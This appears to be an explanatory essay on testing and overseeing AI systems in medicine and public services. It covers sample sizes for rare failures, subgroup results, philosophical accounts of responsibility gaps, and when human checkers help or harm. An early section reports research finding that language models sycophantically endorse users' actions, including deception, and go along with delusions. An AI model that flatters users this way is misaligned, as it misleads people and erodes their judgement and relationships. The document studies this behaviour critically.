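Noticing what people leave unsaid is harder to test. In the Boston clinic, two people said during the chat that they wanted help with something other than the complaint on their record, one with a concern about pregnancy and the other with a concern about mental health. This shows that some patients will tell a machine such things, but not that the machine can notice when they are holding something back. In a text chat, it also cannot notice a limp or a long silence. In a simulation, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when patients had a poor command of English, and such patients may especially need someone to work out what they mean.

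The most worrying weakness is a reluctance to disagree. Moore and colleagues think models probably went along with delusions because of *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks. Therapists sometimes have to challenge their clients, and so do friends when someone describes a quarrel in which he was plainly in the wrong.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who got such replies became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better and trusted the model more.

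User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of this skill, because a system can get higher ratings by failing at it. The trust that Therabot's users reported may be a poor test for the same reason, although in the trial by Hlynsson and colleagues a stronger sense of alliance did predict later improvement. A better test is to describe the same quarrel to the system twice, once from each side. If it tells both people they were right, it is agreeing with whoever is talking.

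### How many clean cases are enough

A dangerous reply may be so rare that a trial never produces one. Suppose a system gets through *n* independent cases without a serious failure, and let *p* be its true failure rate. Each case goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

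1. (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
2. Taking natural logarithms, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.
4. So *p* is about 3/*n*.

After 300 cases without a serious failure, an assessor can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100. Ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 such cases. A service that holds 200,000 conversations a year could therefore pass all 300 cases and still have as many as 2,000 serious failures a year. If one failure turns up in *n* cases, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*.

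In the Boston study, the supervising doctors never had to stop any of AMIE's 100 conversations. That rules out only stop rates above about 3 in 100. The researchers also switched to a faster model halfway through, so each model had only about 50 conversations, and 50 conversations without a stop rule out only rates above 6 in 100. Counting only stops also leaves out three occasions when the supervisors spoke up without stopping the chat, once because AMIE had said that a past operation was still to come.

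The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble those the system will meet in use. If an assessor makes 3,000 test conversations by rewording ten scripts, she has far fewer than 3,000 independent cases. But small differences in wording can matter. Bean and colleagues found two users who described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. A chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

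If therapists make a serious mistake in 1 case in 500, a system that makes one in 1,000 is an improvement. There is still reason to demand thousands of clean cases from the system, even though nobody demands them from a new therapist. An employer has decades of experience of how trained people behave and can expect a new therapist to be roughly like the others. A new model may fail in ways no therapist would, and any blind spot it has will affect its work with every client at once.

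### Averages and the people they leave out

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 adults who used a chatbot from Slingshot AI, a company that employs some of the researchers. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by an average of 0.93 standard deviations, a large effect. Yet 57.2 percent of users were in a group that the researchers classed as not responding. The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the others' improvement came from the chatbot.

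An average can hide something worse than a lack of benefit. Imagine that a clinic tests two chatbots on 1,000 clients each, of whom 50 are suicidal:

| | Failures among 950 other clients | Failures among 50 suicidal clients | Overall success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot A | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Chatbot B | 38 | 2 | 96% |

Chatbot A has the higher average success rate, but it fails two in five of the clients for whom a failure could be fatal. Trials of therapy chatbots often exclude suicidal clients. If this trial does, A looks even better, with a success rate of 99 percent against B's 96.

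Trials also leave people out less deliberately. To take part in the Boston study, patients needed English as their main language and a device other than a phone. Participants tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. Old people who speak little English and own only a phone may be among those who find it hardest to see a doctor, and so have the most to gain from such a system. The study provides almost no evidence of how well the system would work for them.

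Assessors therefore need separate results for each group that could come to serious harm, and the 3/*n* rule applies to each group on its own. If one client in twenty is suicidal, a clinic that tests the system on clients as they arrive will see only about 15 suicidal clients in 300 cases. It would need about 6,000 clients to see 300 who are suicidal.

Nobody could ethically test a chatbot by leaving 300 suicidal people alone with it. Researchers can use actors or language models to play patients instead, but when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the results only weakly matched those from real people. The remaining option is to test the system on real clients while a clinician reads every message and can step in. A clinic that hasn't done this doesn't know how its chatbot responds to people in crisis, even if the chatbot does well on average, so the clinic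 should send them to a person.

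## Settling who answers for the outcome

Even a system that passes every test will sometimes harm someone. If it handles 20,000 cases a year and makes a serious mistake in one in 1,000, about 20 people a year will want to know who is responsible. Philosophers have argued for two decades over whether anyone is responsible in such cases.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The argument goes back to Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, starts with ordinary machines. Someone who buys a machine learns from the manual what it will do, and this gives her control over it. If she burns her house down with a candle, she is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Learning systems upset this arrangement because they change their own rules while people are using them:

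1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning system can predict everything it will do.
3. So when the system causes harm, there may be nobody who had enough knowledge and control to be responsible.
4. The system isn't responsible either. As *Instrumental Robots* explains, most writers on the subject assume that current AI can act on its own to some degree but isn't a moral agent.
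5. Yet it seems that somebody ought to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, meant for places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. A healthy person who gets a false alarm may suffer badly, but the programmer can fairly say that he chose the kind of error that does the least damage. Matthias points out that having a pathologist check every result would make the software unnecessary.

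Matthias accepts that sometimes nobody is responsible for a loss. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, for example, he thinks nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. He worries that such cases will multiply, because he thinks people can't realistically give up learning systems. Nearly twenty years later, in an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he argued that anyone who wants to close the responsibility gap has to confront the technology giants and rich people who can afford to break the rules.

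In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) reached a stricter conclusion about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendered soldiers for reasons of its own, not by mistake. The more autonomous the aircraft is, the less its designers are responsible for what it chose, and nobody can punish the aircraft. Sparrow allows that people could insist on blaming the officer who sent it, but they would then sometimes hold her entirely responsible for something she couldn't control (quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, 2017).

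Sparrow thinks that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. He concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons. His conclusion doesn't apply directly to hospitals, because they don't aim to kill, but a patient's family has much the same claim to an explanation.

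### Tracing harm to the decision to delegate

An obvious reply is that whoever chose to use an unpredictable system is responsible for that choice. Defenders of the responsibility gap answer that if the system is safer overall than people, it would be foolish not to use it. That may be true, but it shows only that the choice was justified, and somebody still made it.

Porter (2021) develops this reply into a theory in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*. In one of her examples, the manager of an excellent care home brings in robots that help residents to stand up. Experts in ageing helped to develop the robots, and each one adapts to its user. Tom, a resident, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a loud lawnmower is running outside, and the robot pulls too hard and wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Nobody foresaw the injury, and arguably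 nobody was negligent.

Porter argues that the harm is still attributable to people at three levels: the manager who handed over the task, the regulators who approved the robot for it, and the developers who set its limits. They authorised a machine to act in a person's place, so Porter thinks its actions count morally as if they had acted themselves. Merely starting something isn't enough, so someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder.

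This makes it fair to judge their conduct, but they aren't necessarily to blame. In Porter's view, they are to blame if they were negligent, left moral values out of the risk assessment, or delegated for a purpose that didn't justify the risk to others. Tom's manager may well escape blame, since the robots help residents and spare staff exhausting work, but a manager who bought the same robots only to cut the wage bill might not.

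Someone who believes in the gap can object that Porter assumes what she needs to prove. If a homeowner hires a careful builder, who then injures a passer-by in a way nobody could have foreseen, most people wouldn't treat the injury as the homeowner's own act. Porter could reply that a builder can bear responsibility himself and a machine can't. But the machine's share doesn't necessarily pass to whoever deployed it, because there may be less responsibility in total.

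Her theory is more convincing as a rule for organisations to adopt than as an account of who was already responsible. It identifies the responsible people by the decisions they knowingly made, so a care home can write down their names before anything goes wrong.

### Whether the gap is a problem

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. A gap is supposed to exist when blame is fitting but there is nobody to blame. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so there must be someone to blame. They conclude that every apparent gap is either an accident, for which no blame is fitting, or a case in which someone is indirectly to blame. A drunk driver, for example, may be unable to steer properly by the time he crashes, but he is to blame for getting into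 the car.

With machines, the indirect blame usually falls on what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call *enablers*, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. *Operators*, who take part directly in the work, often have an excuse. If a factory's safety officers forget a crucial safeguard and a worker is hurt, the safety officers are to blame, not the operators on shift.

This argument refutes less than it seems to. Sparrow can say, without contradiction, that nobody should use a weapon unless someone will be responsible for what it does. He doesn't need to say that blame is both fitting and impossible.

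Their paper is more useful on what people should do beforehand. A *control gap* exists when a system has less control than it morally ought to have or imitate, and so exposes people to unacceptable risk. Enablers have a duty to close these gaps, and are to blame for leaving one open even if nobody has been hurt yet. They can add technical safeguards, restrict where the system may work, or give operators enough understanding and power to correct it. In principle they could also turn the system into a moral agent. A system that makes fewer mistakes than people isn't automatically acceptable, because the standard for machines may be higher.

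Königs, Demirtas and Kasar also doubt that AI creates a special problem. Königs challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to explain why one would be bad, and Demirtas accepts that gaps exist but thinks they are neither new nor troubling. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls such philosophers deflationists and says they believe existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the gap comes down to either the old problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that nobody seems responsible for it, or the question of whether groups can be responsible.

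An old problem can still be serious. Courts and insurers may know how to compensate a widow when a machine kills her husband, just as they do when a falling tree kills someone. But she may also want someone to tell her what happened and to be sorry for it, which an insurance payment doesn't give her.

Danaher goes further than the deflationists. In a 2022 article on tragic choices, he argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A choice is tragic when important moral considerations conflict and no option satisfies them all. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator may feel guilty whichever patient she saves. Danaher says people cope with such a choice by persuading themselves that it isn't really tragic, passing it to someone else, or making it and living with the guilt. Passing it to another person only moves the burden. A machine can make the choice without suffering from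 it, but Danaher thinks people get this benefit only if they accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

People who have never had to make such choices easily overlook this advantage. But a gap that relieves the doctor could also relieve the managers who bought too few ventilators. A hospital can spare its doctors the bedside choice and still have someone who answers for the machine's rule and for the shortage that made a rule necessary.

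### Answering without being to blame

If Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are right, some harms are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but the injured person may still be owed something. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver isn't to blame but is still answerable to the parents, who are entitled to an account of what happened. "I did my best, but I failed" might be enough, but shrugging the death off as bad luck would show the parents contempt.

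On this view, someone is answerable for a harm, even if he did nothing wrong, if he caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener admits he has no conclusive argument for this, and the philosopher David Shoemaker rejects it because we learn nothing about the driver's judgement from the accident. Perhaps the driver owes the parents ordinary decency rather than an answer, but the difference matters little in practice, since he should go and see them either way.

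When AI causes harm, many people meet Kiener's two conditions. Suppose Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and so must any testers, regulators and executives who contributed to it. Adding people doesn't reduce each person's responsibility.

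Kiener therefore thinks AI creates too much responsibility rather than too little. Nobody can demand answers from all these people, yet picking out a few seems arbitrary and unjust.

In earlier work, Kiener argued that people can *make* themselves answerable by declaring that they are, much as they take on an obligation by making a promise. Someone can volunteer to explain, apologise and find out how the injured person is doing, but not to be blamed, because blame is fitting only where there is fault. The volunteer must have taken part in building or using the system, since an apology from a stranger would be empty. On Kiener's later view, she was already answerable, and by stepping forward she lets others turn to her without treating her unfairly.

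Volunteers may be hard to find after a patient has died, so Kiener suggested that organisations could make taking answerability a condition of certain posts. A hospital might appoint a medical director on the understanding that she will answer for what its software does. This also makes his dilemma less severe than it first appears, because picking someone out isn't arbitrary if she accepted the role in advance and has authority over the system.

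### Being exposed to the person harmed

A medical director who has never met the patient can explain and apologise, but the patient's anger may hardly affect her. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think that being affected by such anger matters more than knowledge and control, which they call a "red herring". People often don't know why they acted as they did, but others still hold them responsible. Vallor and Vierkant cite experiments in which hunger, fatigue and unnoticed cues influenced decisions, though psychologists dispute how well some of these findings hold up.

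Vallor and Vierkant think holding people responsible is justified largely by its effects on the future. Being a responsible person is a skill that needs constant upkeep, like mountain biking. Other people's hurt and anger help to maintain that skill, but only in someone who can be affected by them.

The paper compares three cases in which a wrong diagnosis might leave a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a doctor misses the disease and can't say why, even in hindsight. She still knows that she must answer to her patient, and his distress may lead her to check more of her guesses with a colleague. In the second, the patient uploads his test results to an autonomous system. A medic on a large team occasionally checks a sample of the system's diagnoses, but nobody on the team has met the patient, and neither he nor the team knows which member should answer for the mistake. In the third,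 a single medic invented, built and runs the system. He may understand the diagnosis no better than the team did, but he plainly must answer for it.

They call the imbalance in the second case the *vulnerability gap*. The patient is exposed to the system's decisions, but the system isn't exposed to his blame, hurt or demands, and the people behind it are largely shielded from them too.

The third case doesn't quite show that control is irrelevant. The lone inventor had far more control than anyone on the team, since he could have tested the system for another year or never released it. The first case is better evidence, because the doctor is still answerable even though she doesn't know her own reasoning. Vallor and Vierkant accept that large bureaucracies had vulnerability gaps long before AI. They think automation makes the gaps worse by breaking decisions into ever smaller pieces, and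 they admit that they have identified the problem but not solved it.

A clinic can narrow the gap by giving each patient a named doctor who meets him before the system is used and will see him again afterwards. But putting someone in front of the patient isn't enough. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent facing passengers whose flight has been cancelled. Software rebooks them, and the agent can do little more than point them to an app. She is fully exposed to their anger, but she can't use what she learns from it to help them. The passengers know it would be unfair to blame her, and she loses the chance to act well when someone needs her to.

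### Owning the risk or absorbing the blame

Doctors who work with AI could end up like the desk agent. The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman propose a better role in a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes them saying that the clinician's lasting role is "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty" and answering for the decision that follows. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. But choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Good doctors often depart from the guidelines because a patient has several illnesses or wants something different from what the trials measured, and someone has to answer for that decision.

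Parsons and Rodman add that a clinician owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in how it turns out. They think a doctor who knows she will have to answer for the outcome weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose, and that a doctor who expects to see the patient again considers which choices will preserve the relationship if things go badly. This is close to what Susienka calls bearing the moral weight, but Parsons and Rodman focus more on what the doctor does after the decision.

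Having a stake in a decision can make it worse. A doctor who fears a complaint may order a scan that her patient doesn't need, while a system with no career to protect doesn't have that motive. The two conditions are useful for ruling out responsibility that exists only on paper. A doctor who signs forty recommendations without thinking about them hasn't taken responsibility for any of them, however prominently her name appears.

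The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a doctor's position a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, a person in this position absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She is worse off than the airline's desk agent because people believe that she was in charge, whereas the passengers realise that the agent couldn't help them.

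On a form, a doctor who owns a decision looks the same as one who is there to absorb the blame, since each has signed it. To tell them apart, a hospital has to look at whether the doctor saw the evidence, had time to think about it, and could say no without getting into trouble. (How often human checkers catch errors even under good conditions is a separate matter.)

### Four questions to settle beforehand

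Anyone about to hand over a decision can turn the dispute into four questions. Who will know enough to see that harm is likely? Who will be able to change the outcome? Who must explain it to the person harmed? Who must pay compensation? The answers may be four different people.

Suppose Mr Okafor has a disease that will destroy the central vision in one eye unless he gets a course of injections soon. His regional health service uses software to decide which treatments to fund. The software wrongly classifies the damage on his scan as too old to treat and turns him down. Dr Reid has to sign each refusal. She sees a short summary instead of the scan and has about a minute per case, so she signs. Three months later Mr Okafor's specialist gets the refusal overturned, but Mr Okafor has already permanently lost the central vision in that eye.

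The developer had tested the software carefully, a regulator had approved it, and nobody could have predicted that it would misread this scan. Ms Lind, the director of the health service, bought the software and decided how Dr Reid would work.

**Who knew enough?** Responsibility depends partly on what a person could reasonably be expected to know, as *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* notes. Nobody knew that Mr Okafor's refusal was wrong. But the developer knew roughly how often the software misread scans, and Ms Lind could have asked for that figure. Either of them could then have worked out that some patients would wrongly lose their treatment.

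Dr Reid might say that nobody can see inside the software. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* argues that this isn't always an excuse, because people can be at fault for putting themselves in a position where they know less. It adds that a clinic that refuses to use opaque AI is ignorant in another way, since it is left with human bias and error. It concludes that clinicians will be culpably ignorant of something whatever they choose. That is too harsh, because people aren't at fault for ignorance they couldn't have avoided. Dr Reid couldn't have known how the software worked, although someone could have shown her the scan.

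**Who could have changed the outcome?** Dr Reid could formally have done so by withholding her signature, but in practice she had no reason to pick this case out from the others. Ms Lind could have given her the scans and more time, or required an eye specialist to approve every refusal where delay might blind the patient. The developer could have made the software pass doubtful scans to a person.

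The person who explains it to Mr Okafor should be able to find out what went wrong, apologise on behalf of the service, and change how it handles the next patient. That suggests Ms Lind or a senior doctor with authority over the software. If the service sends Dr Reid alone, she can say she is sorry but can't promise him that it won't happen again.

The health service and the developer can settle who pays without deciding who is to blame. The health service could commit to compensating anyone harmed by a wrong refusal, and agree in its contract with the developer how they will divide the cost. Da Silva (2024), in *When to fill responsibility gaps*, proposes that a gap needs filling only if, among other conditions, there is no other way to achieve the good that holding someone responsible would achieve. By this condition, the gap often doesn't need filling to provide compensation, because an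 insurance fund can pay it when nobody is at fault, but a fund can't provide a sincere apology.

The theories give noticeably different verdicts on the same facts:

| View | Who is responsible for Mr Okafor's loss |
| --- | --- |
| Matthias | Possibly nobody, since no one could predict or control this refusal |
| Sparrow, if his argument extends beyond war | Nobody, so the service shouldn't have let the software refuse treatment |
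| Porter | Ms Lind, the regulator and the developer. Whether they are to blame depends on why they delegated and how they weighed the risk |
| Veluwenkamp and Hindriks | Ms Lind, indirectly, if she exposed patients to an unacceptable risk. Dr Reid has an excuse |
| Kiener | Everyone who contributed, including Dr Reid, owes him an answer, even if none of them was at fault |
| Vallor and Vierkant | Unclear, because nobody he trusted with his sight made the decision and has to face him |
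| Parsons and Rodman | A clinician should have owned the decision, but Dr Reid's signature didn't amount to owning it |

Danaher's argument doesn't apply here, because misreading a scan isn't a tragic choice. It would apply if the software had read the scan correctly but the service could fund the injections for only one of two patients who needed them.

The verdicts also change with the facts. If Dr Reid had studied the scan for twenty minutes and agreed with the software, she would own the decision in Parsons and Rodman's sense, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could blame her directly if she had been careless. If the developer had known that the software misread scans like Mr Okafor's and kept quiet, even Matthias could hold the developer responsible, because the error would have been predictable.

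On the original facts, Ms Lind is answerable on most of the views that make anyone answerable, but Dr Reid's name is on Mr Okafor's letter. Ms Lind could have noticed this mismatch before the software refused anybody by writing a name beside each of the four questions. If she had written Dr Reid's name beside "explain" and someone else's beside "change the outcome", she would have had to give Dr Reid the scans, the time and the authority to refuse, or put her own name on the letters.

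## Overseeing the system, widening its authority and withdrawing it

Dr Reid's signature did nothing to protect Mr Okafor's sight. The health service had a *human in the loop*, a person who must check or approve individual outputs before they take effect. It also needed someone to regularly check how often the software misread scans, and to stop it from refusing treatment if the error rate was too high.

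Kuflik says people must keep what he calls *background oversight*. They can reasonably defer to an expert, human or computer, without checking every decision, as long as they review its work at least periodically and are prepared to take the authority back. For example, a patient doesn't inspect her surgeon's stitches as he makes them, but the hospital should still review his results.

A hospital could give some of this review to another AI system, which might notice a rise in errors sooner than a committee would. Someone would still have to decide whether to trust that system, so people would keep oversight at a higher level. Kuflik's requirement therefore holds however accurate machines become. The case for a human in the loop is less secure, because it depends largely on whether human checks improve the decisions.

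### The case against a human checker

Emanuel and his co-authors think that in much of medicine, doctors' checks on AI will soon stop improving results. Their JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026), argues that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, so a doctor who steps in to correct it is likely to make its results worse. They reject Robert Wachter's prediction that doctors aided by AI will give the best care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class".

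According to Medical Economics, they attribute this partly to *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About 75 percent of studies found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. They also expect doctors who rely on AI to lose skill. Chess is a possible precedent, since by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of a human and a computer. But a chess computer has the full position to work from, while a medical AI may lack information that the doctor knows and nobody entered.

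*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on tasks such as classifying images and predicting house prices. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. MIT Sloan lists creating content among the tasks where combinations are most likely to succeed.

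This result is compatible with AI improving people's work, though Martech Zone, a marketing site, misreports it as showing that people and AI together do worse than either alone. Suppose a doctor gets 70 cases in 100 right, the AI gets 90, and the doctor using the AI gets 80. The doctor does better with the AI than without it, even though the AI alone does best. If the law or the hospital won't let the AI decide alone, that improvement is a good reason to let the doctor use it. Such improvements may also explain why most of the 140 studies in a 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reported benefits for human-AI teams.

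Emanuel and his co-authors also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than medical AI alone. The review gives a reason to doubt that doctors add accuracy, but it doesn't show that they reduce it. A randomised simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found no significant difference between doctors using AI and the AI alone, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

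A 2024 study is a stronger example. According to the medical reference service epocrates, GPT-4 scored 92 percent on its own, while doctors using it scored 76 percent. Most of the doctors' lost marks must be due to their not using what the model could have told them.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few of them can have used anything like a current model. Combinations of people and AI did badly when the AI was the better partner, which is now more often the case. But a person can question a current model about its answer, which was rarely possible with the older systems. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made the combination better than its best member in the older experiments, and argues that people need to learn from working with a system.

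Emanuel and his co-authors, two of whom have financial interests in medical AI, acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. They also note that a few studies since 2024 found doctors matching or beating AI, for example on cases with atypical features, and that language models remain unpredictable when testers try to make them fail. Their essay is a forecast that AI will be ready to do "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work alone by 2030.

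### How a careful checker can add mistakes

It may seem paradoxical that someone who catches errors could leave more of them behind. Suppose the benefits office's software decides 1,000 disability claims and an official checks them all:

1. The software gets 4 percent of the claims wrong, so it makes 40 wrong decisions and 960 right ones.
2. The official catches half the wrong decisions, which leaves 20.
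3. She also overturns 3 percent of the right decisions, which adds 28.8 wrong ones.
4. The total is 48.8 wrong decisions, or 4.88 percent. Without her it would have been 4 percent.

She adds more mistakes than she catches, although her manager would probably be pleased with her. She leaves 97 percent of the software's right decisions alone and catches half of its mistakes, but the software makes 24 right decisions for every wrong one. In 100 decisions, she would on average catch two mistakes and overrule about three right decisions.

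To find the point at which she starts to help, let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors she catches, and *w* the share of right decisions she overturns. She removes *e* × *c* errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *w*. She therefore helps only if *w* is less than *ec* / (1 − *e*). Here that is 0.02 / 0.96, or about 2.1 percent. The limit gets stricter as the software improves:

| Software's error rate | Share of right decisions that a checker who catches half the errors can overturn before she does harm |
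| --- | --- |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 4% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

An official who overturns 3 percent of right decisions is a clear help when she oversees software that errs in 10 percent of cases. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 4 percent, she becomes a hindrance, even though she hasn't changed. An office should repeat this calculation whenever it changes the software, which requires finding out afterwards which of her corrections were right.

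The calculation assumes that overturning a wrong decision produces the right one. That is true when the only options are to approve or refuse a claim, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, so the limit for her is stricter.

Checkers can also fail by trusting the software too much, which psychologists call *automation bias*. An official who approves everything leaves the error rate at 4 percent. Complicated tasks and time pressure seem to make automation bias more likely.

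The sum also gives every mistake the same weight. The official removes 20 errors and adds 28.8, so her checks still reduce total harm if the errors she removes are, on average, more than 1.44 times as harmful as those she adds. If she checks only refusals, each error she catches lets a disabled person keep an income, and each error she makes means the office pays somebody who didn't qualify. Most people would probably think that worth it, even if she added many more errors for each one she removed. The same error rates would be very hard to defend if she checked only approvals.

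A human checker can offer more than accuracy. An official who has read the file and agreed with the refusal of a claim can explain it to the claimant as her own decision, and some of the arguments for a human judge would support keeping her even if this led to slightly more errors. But if she hasn't made up her own mind about the case, she is only in a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for a system she has little control over.

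### When people do catch the machine's mistakes

The best evidence for human checkers comes from a technical fault at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a program that gave reports a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled the highest-risk reports "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those. The county later discovered that the fault had corrupted some of the program's inputs, so staff had been seeing some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares recalculated scores with what staff had done, using data on 11,802 reports.

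Staff investigated 66 percent of the reports labelled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Social workers found that more than half of the families they visited because of underrated reports needed services, compared with 15 percent of the families they visited because of the other reports.

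These staff rejected 43 percent of the mistaken labels and about a third of all the labels. By the arithmetic above, that might suggest poor checking, but rejecting a correct label wasn't necessarily a mistake, because staff also had to consider what the caller said and whether anyone had recently investigated the family. The study doesn't establish whether staff did better than the program would have done alone with correct inputs, but it does show that they noticed a problem nobody had planned for. The problem was in the live connection to the county's records, so a test on stored cases could easily have missed it.

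De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still look at the county's records, including the information the program was getting wrong, and that they had learned to do the work before scores were introduced. The program gave no explanation of its scores, and the researchers aren't sure whether one would have helped. A list of its inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have led staff to think they didn't need to open the records.

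A checker is most useful when she has information the system lacks. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson recalls working in intensive care with neurological patients whose scans and scores showed no change. More than once she felt that something was wrong, acted on it, and was right. She had been at the bedside, so she had more information than the scans and scores provided. Her story can't show how often instinct helps, because people remember such occasions better than their false alarms.

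Doctors and AI also tend to miss different things. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study that combined doctors' diagnoses of over 2,000 written cases with those of five language models. The combined answers were more accurate than those of doctors or models alone. This was a simulation in which a set method merged the answers, so no doctor could overrule a correct one on a hunch. A hospital could approximate this by having doctors write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, then review the case if the two disagree.

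Checkers seem to do better still when they can rewrite an answer, not just accept or reject it. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, thirty health professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 85 percent of the ratings were 4 or higher when doctors had revised an AI's draft, compared with 65 percent for doctors writing alone and 53 percent for the AI alone. The study used invented scenarios at a single hospital, but it fits the finding that combinations of people and AI do well at creating things.

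### Checking fewer decisions

Human checkers are often more useful when they have fewer cases to check. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists. By one measure, an AI model read chest X-rays better than 78 percent of them, but its help did not make them more accurate on average, because they gave its readings too little weight. According to the report, Rajpurkar proposes letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and giving the rest to clinicians.

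Suppose the benefits software rates its decisions on 100 of the 1,000 claims as uncertain, and those include 20 of its 40 errors. If the official checks only those 100, as accurately as before, she catches 10 errors and wrongly overturns 2.4 of the 80 right decisions. The total falls from 40 errors to 32.4, and she has a tenth of the work. With more time for each claim, she would probably do better.

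This works only if the software has low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong. If it had been confident about Mr Okafor's scan, it would not have passed his case to anyone. The office therefore also needs to recheck a random sample of the decisions the software made with high confidence.

Another approach is to make decisions harder to overturn, as Allegheny County did with its mandatory label. Suppose the official checks all 1,000 claims, but a colleague has to agree before she can overturn anything. The colleague backs nine in ten of her good corrections and one in three of her bad ones. That leaves 22 uncaught errors and adds 9.6 new ones, for an error rate of 3.16 percent. The drawback is that a claimant with an unusual case now has to convince two people.

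### What checkers need from their employer

Rules that rely on people to check an AI system can be unfair to those people. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious. If she goes along with the tool, the patient may have treatment he doesn't need. But agreeing is safer for her even when she is correct, because if she overrides the tool she has to reassure the patient, document her reasons for not doing a biopsy, and risk being liable if the tool was right.

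The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs, which assumes that clinicians can reliably spot the errors. Some argue that keeping a clinician in the loop in this way shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention.

A hospital can test this instead of assuming it. It can mix cases with known answers into a doctor's list, some with the AI's mistakes left in, and count how many mistakes she catches (*c* in the sum above) and how many right answers she overturns (*w*). Until it has these figures, it shouldn't count her as a safeguard when deciding whether the AI is safe enough to use.

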